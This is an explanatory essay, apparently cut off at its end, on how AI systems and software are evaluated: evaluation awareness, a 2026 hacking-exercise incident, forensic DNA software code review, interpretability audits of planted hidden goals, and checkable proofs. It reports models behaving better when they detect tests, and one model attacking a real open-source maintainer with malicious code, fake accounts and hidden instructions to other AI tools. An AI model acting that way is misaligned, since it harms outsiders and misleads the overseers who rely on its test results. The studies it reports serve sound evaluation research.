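Most leaderboards rank models, but people use products that combine a model with documents, filters and tools, so even a sound benchmark may measure the wrong thing. Singapore's AI safety institute warns in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that a model with a strong leaderboard score may still fail inside such a product. A model that sometimes invents historical facts could, as a customer-service chatbot, invent a refund policy. The institute advises evaluators to access the product as its users do and to test it on the work it will do. For software that writes medical notes, that means summarizing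 conversations between doctors and patients rather than answering multiple-choice questions. The institute also tells evaluators to list the failures that would be unacceptable however good the average result, and to retest until those are gone. A manager who doesn't understand the statistics can still ask a vendor for that list.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could detect an official emissions test and run the engine more cleanly during the test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models can pick up a similar ability from training, because their training text includes a great deal about AI tests and they can detect when a situation looks artificial. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

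Researchers have several ways to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The simplest is to read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions that it may be in a test. Another is to show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an area under the curve of 0.83, against 0.92 for people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to do so. The two can differ widely, because a model that never mentions a test may still identify one correctly when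 asked.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested without writing anything about it, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also examines their internal activity. An investigator uses tools to read this activity, and a second AI system scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from the company's own report on the model, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The essay criticises the report for including little or nothing on how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

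AI models can perform worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the true purpose of the test changed its performance substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed it substantially in the opposite direction. A model's belief about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its performance more than knowing that it is being tested.

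#### The incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To see everything they could do, it left them connected to the real internet and turned off some of their safety filters. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

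In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and it tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

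*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then replayed the incident, with another program standing in for the internet. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real. They then either let the model carry on or asked it questions about the situation.

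With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Anyone who tested the model by asking it what it should do would have expected it to behave much better than it did.

The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly bad argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task, and they call this "motivated reasoning". They acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect, since they don't know how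 Anthropic trained the model.

Five of the other six models in the replay also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do harm. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models, all Anthropic's.

#### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack outsiders. They recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code, and read its reasoning in the other runs to see why it stopped before that point. Transcripts often contained several reasons, so the last column below is a rough guide.

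| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack | Main stated reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
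| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have perfect records, but neither record is as reassuring as it looks. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see how to make an attack work, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might succeed. OpenAI's two later models did attack. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons for stopping, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that somebody was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at spotting the test.

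GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt. The attacks were still outside its instructions, but the 32% figure could overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

#### How much a clean record is worth

A small calculation shows how recognition weakens the evidence from good behaviour. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes n tests, only (1 − r)n of them reveal anything about its behaviour when it thinks the situation is real. The upper limit on its failure rate is then not 3/n but

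3 / ((1 − r)n)

If a model passes 1,000 tests and recognises none of them, the limit is 0.3%. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit is 3%, and if it recognises them all, there is no limit. These limits assume the worst case, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But an evaluator who wants to rule out the worst case needs a value for r, and the ways of measuring it gave 2% and 45% for the same model on the same exercises.

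Bad behaviour in a test remains informative, even though a developer might excuse it by saying the model knew the situation was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to accept this excuse, because some models also state that they are in a simulation when they are in real use. In July, Mythos 5 stated this while attacking a real person.

Evaluators have tried several ways to recover the lost evidence. One is to make tests more realistic or, as AISI did, to build them by replaying records of real events. AISI left GPT-6 Astra's results out of that part of its study because the model was too suspicious of the replay. Another is to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, which is direct evidence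 that the awareness had been improving its results. A third is to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference. Only a company with access to its customers' traffic can make this comparison, so outsiders have to take the result on trust.

Realistic tests can also cause harm. AISI's exercise was realistic because it was connected to the internet, but that connection also exposed real people to attack, and they were attacked. The institute no longer connects its hacking tests to the internet by default. This makes the tests safer but may also make them easier to recognise as tests.

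### Trials in the place of use

The strongest evidence that a tool works comes from using it on the people it is meant for and comparing them with similar people who did not get it. A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups should differ only in the tool and its effects. The developer can't have fitted the system to these people in advance. The trial also measures what happens when busy staff read the output or ignore it.

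Few AI systems have been tested in a trial as large as the Swedish one that Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. About 106,000 women who came for breast screening took part. For half, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is normal practice in Sweden. For the other half, an AI program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Earlier results showed that this cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

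The researchers followed the women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed. Screening with AI had detected 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

Cancers that appear between screenings are a stricter measure, because they include those that radiologists missed and tend to be more dangerous. The AI group had 82 and the other group had 93. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure, but it did not show that it was better.

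The counts also affect how to interpret the 80.5%. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 65 more in the AI group. Screening with AI detected 76 extra cancers, while only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years, so most of the extra ones would not have caused symptoms in that time. Some would have done so later, and finding them early may have saved lives, but others might never have caused symptoms. Telling these apart takes a longer follow-up, and the trial did not measure deaths.

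Even after a trial this good, a hospital elsewhere can't be sure it would get the same results. The trial took place in one part of Sweden, with one AI program, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a trial there would compare the program with a different kind of ordinary care. Less experienced radiologists might benefit more from the program's marks, or might make more mistakes by following them.

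The software has also changed since the trial. The women were screened in 2021 and 2022, and the results for cancers diagnosed between screenings appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, and its maker has since released newer versions. These may well be better, but the trial didn't test them. A new trial of the same design would again need two years of follow-up after the last woman's screening, and by then the maker might have replaced that version too.

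## What can be learned from reading code and inspecting a model's internals

Reading a program's code may reveal faults that no test has triggered, because the code determines what the program does with every input, while tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. The nearest equivalent for a learned model is to examine its weights and the numbers it computes as it runs. Both kinds of inspection have exposed faults, but both miss many others.

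### What a code reviewer does

Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. A reviewer usually starts with the documents that accompany it, such as the requirements, the list of known bugs and the log of changes. She then reads the most important parts of the code and compares them with the published description of the method. In a dynamic review, she also builds the program from the code and runs it on inputs she chooses.

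Reading code is good for finding an undocumented step, a missing safety check, or a formula that differs from the published one. It is much worse for finding faults that appear only when many parts interact on unusual data. It also can't show that the method suits the real world, since a program can correctly implement a bad method.

In a New Jersey murder case, the prosecution relied on STRmix, a program that interprets mixtures of DNA from several people. The defence hired two software experts to review the program's code, as Judge Lemieux (2025) describes in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*. One of them, Paul Martin, skimmed two versions and read parts of each closely. He noticed that the older version lacked the newer one's safeguard against numbers too large for the space the computer sets aside for them. This was a weakness, but he didn't show that it had ever produced a wrong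 result.

The other expert, Nathaniel Adams, had three days with the older version and never got a working copy to run, partly because he lacked a licence file. He therefore couldn't confirm that the code in front of him was the code used in the case. (The judge criticised him for not asking the developers for help, as Martin had done.)

### Why no program can check all other programs

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no automatic procedure can read the code of any given program and always decide correctly whether the program behaves as required. This result is known as Rice's theorem.

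Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program would ever report a false DNA match. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, reports a false match if the checker predicts it never will, and never reports one if the checker predicts it will. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still analyse particular programs, few of which were written to defeat analysis. Checking tools avoid the problem by sometimes reporting "can't tell", or by accepting only programs written in a restricted style. With enough work, engineers can prove that some programs are correct on every input. A person can often understand a short piece of code completely, which is how reviewers in New York found an undisclosed step in the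 city's DNA software.

### The Forensic Statistical Tool

Crime laboratories compare DNA at a fixed set of places, called loci, where people carry different variants, called alleles. When several people have touched a gun, their alleles are mixed together, and some may be missing. Software then calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hₚ) / Pr(E | H_d)

Here E is the DNA data, Hₚ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and H_d is the hypothesis that an unrelated person did instead. A ratio above 1 supports Hₚ and a ratio below 1 supports H_d. The program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios together.

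New York City's medical examiner developed its own program for this, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2010. A state commission approved it after a validation study on 439 mixtures whose contributors were known. The office began using FST in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately, and brought it back in June with changes it did not report to the commission. It then used FST in about 1,350 cases and for years successfully opposed requests to see the code. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant evidence. ProPublica reported that she was the first judge to make the laboratory give the code to the defence.

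The defence experts found a function in FST that deleted whole loci from the calculation. For each locus, the function added up how common the sample's alleles were in each of four population groups. If the total reached 97% in any group, the program dropped the locus without telling the user. Such a locus often provides little evidence, because nearly everyone carries the alleles found in the sample. But if a suspect carries an allele missing from the sample, the locus is evidence in his favour, and FST discarded it.

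After Caproni made the code public, others could measure the function's effect. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran FST on the office's validation samples with the function on and then off. The function deleted data in 104 of the 439 mixtures. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had contributed to none of them, making 28,000 comparisons.

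The researchers concluded that the function pushed results towards implicating innocent people. Their table of results, which uses the lowest of FST's four ratios, as the office's reports did, is more mixed. FST wrongly pointed towards a non-contributor in 23 comparisons whether the function was on or off, though not always for the same people. Nine of the 23 counted as at least "moderate" support for the prosecution with the function on, compared with five with it off. The effect on the overall error rate was therefore small, but a few people would have got a different result, and none of them could have known why. The researchers found no evidence that the office had meant to disadvantage defendants.

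### State v. Pickett

In April 2017 two men fired into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett's DNA to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the program's source code, and the trial judge refused. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision.

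TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, the company that makes it, estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all. The company had offered to let a defence expert inspect the code under supervision, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic penalty of $1 million for breaking the agreement. Perlin's estimate ended up helping the defence, because the judges reasoned that if reading the code took that long, an expert who could read it but not run it could not review it meaningfully.

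Perlin argued that nobody needed to see the code, because more than thirty validation studies already showed that TrueAllele worked. The court counted 36, all by the company, crime laboratories or both. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Eighteen other courts had earlier refused to order an independent review of the code. The judges in this case found that those courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and studies, and that the later ones had followed the first ruling without further scrutiny.

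The judges also pointed out that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. A breathalyser reading can be checked against a blood test, but nobody can look up whether the right ratio for a smear of DNA on a gun is a thousand or a million. This is a good argument for reading the code, but testing is still of some use. If a program's ratios are sound, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, and testers can count how many do. This check is impractical for ratios in the trillions because it would take trillions of comparisons.

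The court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which lets experts use the code in the case but forbids them to pass it on. A defendant must still show a specific need to obtain source code, and the judge must consider how precise the request is and how to protect the company's secrets.

### Do validation studies make code review unnecessary?

New York's experience is a fair test of Perlin's argument. The medical examiner also had a validation study but changed the program afterwards, so the study was not evidence about the version the laboratory used in real cases. Repeating the study after the change would have been sensible, but it might well not have revealed a problem, since the later comparison found the same number of false matches with and without the function. Matthews and colleagues had to switch the function on and off to see its effect, which they could do only because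 somebody had read the code and found it.

Reading the code, however, did not reveal how often the function deleted data or how much difference that made; finding out required running the program. Testing can also find coding errors before code review does. The New Jersey Appellate Division conceded that this had happened with STRmix, although it counted STRmix's errors among its reasons for ordering disclosure.

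Reports of coding errors also need checking. STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the Pickett case contained incorrect statements about its software. According to one of those briefs, an error had forced laboratories to issue new likelihood ratios in 24 criminal cases. Mats Heimdahl, who co-wrote that brief, testified in the Caneiro case, and Lemieux found that cross-examination had shown Heimdahl's account of the recalculated ratios to be inaccurate.

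### What courts and standards bodies have decided since

Federal judges have been less willing to order disclosure. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the use of TrueAllele against Hunter Anderson, who was charged with illegally possessing a gun. The program had produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Judge Bove's opinion for the court, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), held that the defence did not need the source code because it could test the program without it. The defence had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 other DNA profiles to test it with. Cybergenetics had also run the same data through five unaffiliated programs and got similar ratios.

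The five programs are good evidence against a coding error unique to TrueAllele. They are weaker evidence against a mistake common to the whole approach, because Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. The government's expert put the chance of a false match at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody could have measured that directly, because by the rule of three it would take 438 trillion comparisons without a false match. The figure therefore depends on the mathematical model being right.

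Defence experts had already seen TrueAllele's code in another federal case, *United States v. Ellis*. One of them testified for Anderson and identified no specific error in it. Bove took this as a sign that the demand for the code lacked merit. The lack of an identified error counts only slightly in the program's favour, because the expert had wanted more access than he got and the protective order from *Ellis* still applied to what he had seen.

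Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, judges have admitted TrueAllele evidence more than fifty times and appeals courts have ruled in its favor in all nine appeals over its reliability. *Pickett* is consistent with this record because the court ruled on access to the code and left reliability for later. In the Caneiro case, the court also ruled in favor of STRmix, after twelve days of testimony and argument and more than 180 exhibits.

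Standards for DNA software mostly call for testing. Guidelines that an FBI-linked scientific group published in 2015 don't require code review. Defence experts prefer a general software engineering standard, IEEE 1012, under which people independent of the developer check the most critical systems. Lemieux noted that this standard is voluntary, and Bove declined to take a side on its technical merits. In 2016 a group of presidential science advisers recommended that independent scientists evaluate both the method and whether the software carries it out correctly. In 2024 a NIST review still found too little public data for an outside assessment of these programs.

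### The case against simply publishing code

Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a computer system to account. It isn't sufficient because even experts may misread code, and a program's behaviour also depends on its data and any random choices it makes. The public also can't tell whether the published program is the one that made a particular decision. Adams ran into this last problem when he couldn't build a copy of STRmix.

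They argue that publication is unnecessary because people usually need to know only that an agency fixed its rules in advance, applied the same rules to everyone, and chose rules with certain required properties. An agency could publish a kind of digital fingerprint of its program before using it, then later prove cryptographically that a decision came from that program without revealing the program. This would be useful where openness does harm. For example, if a tax authority published its code for choosing whom to audit, tax cheats could adjust their returns to avoid an audit.

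A fingerprint would have shown that FST changed between April and June 2011, which the state commission did not learn at the time, but not whether the change was good. Cryptography can prove that an agency followed its rule, but someone still has to examine the rule itself, and a defendant's expert may need the code to do that.

### Looking inside a learned model

A reviewer can read the code of a learned model quickly but will learn very little from it. A programmer can write the code that runs a large language model in about a thousand lines, and much the same code will run a helpful model or a harmful one, because the difference is in the weights. Researchers who want to know what a model has learned therefore study its activations, the numbers it computes from the weights for each input.

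One method is to train a probe, a simple formula for detecting one kind of information. Researchers run the model on examples of two known types, such as honest and dishonest answers, and record the activations. They fit the formula to tell the two types apart, then test it on new examples. If it works, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. The probe may also be detecting something else that differed between the examples, such as their length.

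Researchers can use feature dictionaries without knowing in advance what they are looking for. They record a model's activations over a large amount of text, then train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each set of activations by adding together a few entries from a dictionary of many thousands. They read the passages that activate an entry most strongly and give the entry a label, such as "criticism of government". The label is an interpretation and can be wrong, and the rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly.

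With circuit tracing, researchers go further and try to work out how a model reaches an answer. They pick one answer, trace which features contributed to it, and then change some of those features to see whether the answer changes as predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This kind of experiment is better evidence than a feature's label, but the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

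### Auditors against planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave it to four teams who didn't know what the goal was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, did not.

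*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

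The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
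| Chat, plus supplying the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

With each of the three best tools, a second AI system wrote varied prompts and the auditor read the replies. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. None of these tools involves reading the model's internals, but an ordinary chat window usually doesn't offer these tools, so an outside auditor would need more access than a customer gets, though not necessarily access to the weights.

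Tools that examine or alter a model's internals helped only on the easier models. On models trained from documents and given the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training. On these models, the auditor succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

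Inspection had some clear successes. One group of models gave answers that were subtly sceptical of laws to regulate AI. On one of these models, the auditor found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a feature dictionary. The dictionary turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government. Even on this model, two of the questioning tools did better, with 15 successful runs each.

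Auditors also failed to follow up on good evidence. For a model that faked programming solutions, the dictionary revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code. Adjusting a model's activations towards honesty often made it produce false confessions of faults, and the auditor spent its time investigating them.

These success rates don't translate directly into the chance of finding a flaw in a commercial model. The auditor knew there was something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues think behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge by themselves. Stronger auditors may do better than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Because every model in the test had a planted flaw, the results don't show how often an auditor would wrongly report a flaw in a sound one. In *Auditing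 Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues included both sound models and models that deliberately underperformed, and the auditors could not reliably tell them apart.

Theorists have also shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in a model that no efficient inspection will detect. If an auditor with access to the weights finds no flaws, that is therefore useful evidence about the kinds of flaws the auditor's methods can find, but it doesn't prove that the model has none.

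### What a layperson gains from experts on both sides

A defendant who can't read code still benefits when his own expert can read it. In the New York case, the defence's experts had a reason to look for problems and found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed to anyone. Because they could point to the exact lines, the laboratory could not simply deny that the function existed, and other researchers could later measure what it did.

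Letting an opponent read the code can also make praise of it more believable. Martin was working for the defence when he testified that STRmix's code was professional and well written. A judge without software training has more reason to believe this from him than from the company that sells the program. However, he had not been looking for bugs, and Lemieux described his opinions as mostly superficial impressions, while still giving them significant weight.

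When an opposing expert reports no faults, a layperson can ask whether he had the version that produced the result, whether he could run it or only look at it, how long he had, and whether he is free to describe what he found. When Adams reviewed STRmix, he couldn't be sure he had the right version, couldn't run it, and had three days. He also said that earlier agreements prevented him from discussing what he had seen in previous reviews. His failure to identify a specific error was therefore weak evidence that the code had none.

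Most people will never have an expert to inspect a system for them, but they can benefit from someone else's expert if the findings become public. Caproni's first order let only the people involved in one case discuss FST's code. When she lifted it, defence lawyer Christopher Flood told ProPublica that everyone who had been the subject of an FST report could now find out how inaccurate that report was. They would still need someone to run the program for them.

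## Answers that can be checked without trusting the system that gave them

The defence could not tell from FST's likelihood ratio whether the program had calculated it correctly, so they had to investigate the program. Other answers can be checked on their own. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone with a calculator can multiply the two factors in a few seconds, though finding them by hand takes some patience. If the product is 8,051, the answer is right, even if the program is badly written or found the factors by chance. A checkable answer like this one comes with something that lets others confirm it without trusting its source.

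Even with factors, only some answers are this convenient. If the program reports that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself, there is nothing to multiply. A sceptic could try dividing it by each of the 24 prime numbers up to 89, but that is the work the program was supposed to save. (Shorter proofs exist for very large primes, but checking them takes more mathematics.)

### Checking a calculation with coin flips

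Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, takes n³ multiplications by the school method, or a billion when n is 1,000. If a program reports that the product is C, repeating the calculation would take just as long. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper check. Make a column r of n numbers, flipping a fair coin to set each one to 0 or 1, and see whether

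A(Br) = Cr

Computing Br first and then multiplying the result by A keeps the total for both sides to about 3n² multiplications, or three million instead of a billion. If C is right, the two sides always match.

If C is wrong, the two sides match at most half the time. A wrong C differs from the true product in at least one place, say by an amount d in row i and column j. If every coin flip stays fixed except the one for the jth number in r, changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides in row i by d, so the gap can't be zero in both cases. At least one of the two equally likely outcomes of that flip therefore exposes the error.

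For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If a program outputs 51 instead of 50, the check catches the mistake when the random vector r is (0, 1) or (1, 1) and misses it when r is (0, 0) or (1, 0). Each repeat with new coin flips halves the chance of a miss. After 20 rounds, the chance that a wrong product passes is at most 1 in 1,048,576, and for 1,000-by-1,000 matrices all 20 rounds together take only 6% of the work of multiplying the matrices again.

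This limit is much more reliable than a failure rate estimated from tests. The randomness comes from the checker's own coin flips, so the limit holds for every pair of matrices, however unusual. It holds even for a program written to cheat, as long as the program answers before the checker flips the coins.

QR factorization, the task in two of the GPU contests, has a similar check. The two matrices it produces from A are Q, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and R, which has only zeros below the diagonal. A user can confirm an answer by calculating two residuals, or leftover errors:

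‖A − QR‖ / ‖A‖ and ‖QᵀQ − I‖

The bars stand for the overall size of a matrix, Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A large value on the left means that Q and R don't multiply back to A. A large value on the right means that some of Q's columns don't have length 1 or aren't at right angles to each other. Computers round their numbers, so the residuals are rarely exactly zero and the user must decide how large an error to accept.

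Software can run this check on every output, not only on test cases, and switch to a slower standard routine whenever an answer fails. Even the winning entry that failed the audit would then mostly slow its users down instead of giving them wrong answers. The full check takes about as much arithmetic as the factorization, but Freivalds' trick of multiplying by random columns reduces the work here too. With rounding, however, the limit of one half on the chance of missing an error no longer applies to errors close to the size that the user has decided to accept.

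### A proof of 17 million lines

A mathematical proof can also be checked, at least in principle, because a patient reader can confirm each step without trusting the author. Long proofs exhaust readers, though, so mathematicians increasingly check them with Lean, a type of software called a proof assistant. A small program inside Lean, the proof checker, tests every step of a finished proof against fixed rules of logic and accepts or rejects the proof.

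On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every input at which the function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from a known family of exceptions.

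Most of the usual reasons for believing a proof were missing, but the proof checkers did not rely on any of them. As Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, with no comments and no paper. A prose version had run past 250,000 pages. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself. The announcement also came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though Alpöge rejected the cynical explanation of the timing.

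On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

Alpöge's proof fared better. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it met four conditions (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

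#### The statement is right

Somebody has to confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, the Lean version reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

This came from Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain together, not from Alpöge. Experts in Lean and number theory had already read and vetted it, which rules out a proof of some other claim under a famous name. That mistake is easy to make. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

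Some indirect evidence also suggested that the statement was right. According to Maier, others combined Alpöge's theorem with existing Lean code and derived Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A badly garbled statement would probably not have produced that inequality.

#### The library compiles

Lean also has to compile the library, which means processing all its files without an error. Andrew Sutherland at MIT did this first, followed by Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon University. Within a day dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. This rules out missing files and code that works only on its author's computer.

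Few people have a computer powerful enough to check a very long proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Compiling alone is weak evidence that a theorem has been proved, because a Lean user can write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland therefore had Lean list every axiom behind the main theorems. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) record only the three that Lean users normally rely on.

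#### The code proves that statement

A library can appear to prove the right statement while changing what its terms mean. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that users can override Lean's definition of the natural numbers and then "prove" something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. To rule this out for Alpöge's theorem, the community wrote a separate file that contained the hypothesis and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in the proof checker con-leche, then confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in the file.

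#### Independent proof checkers accept it

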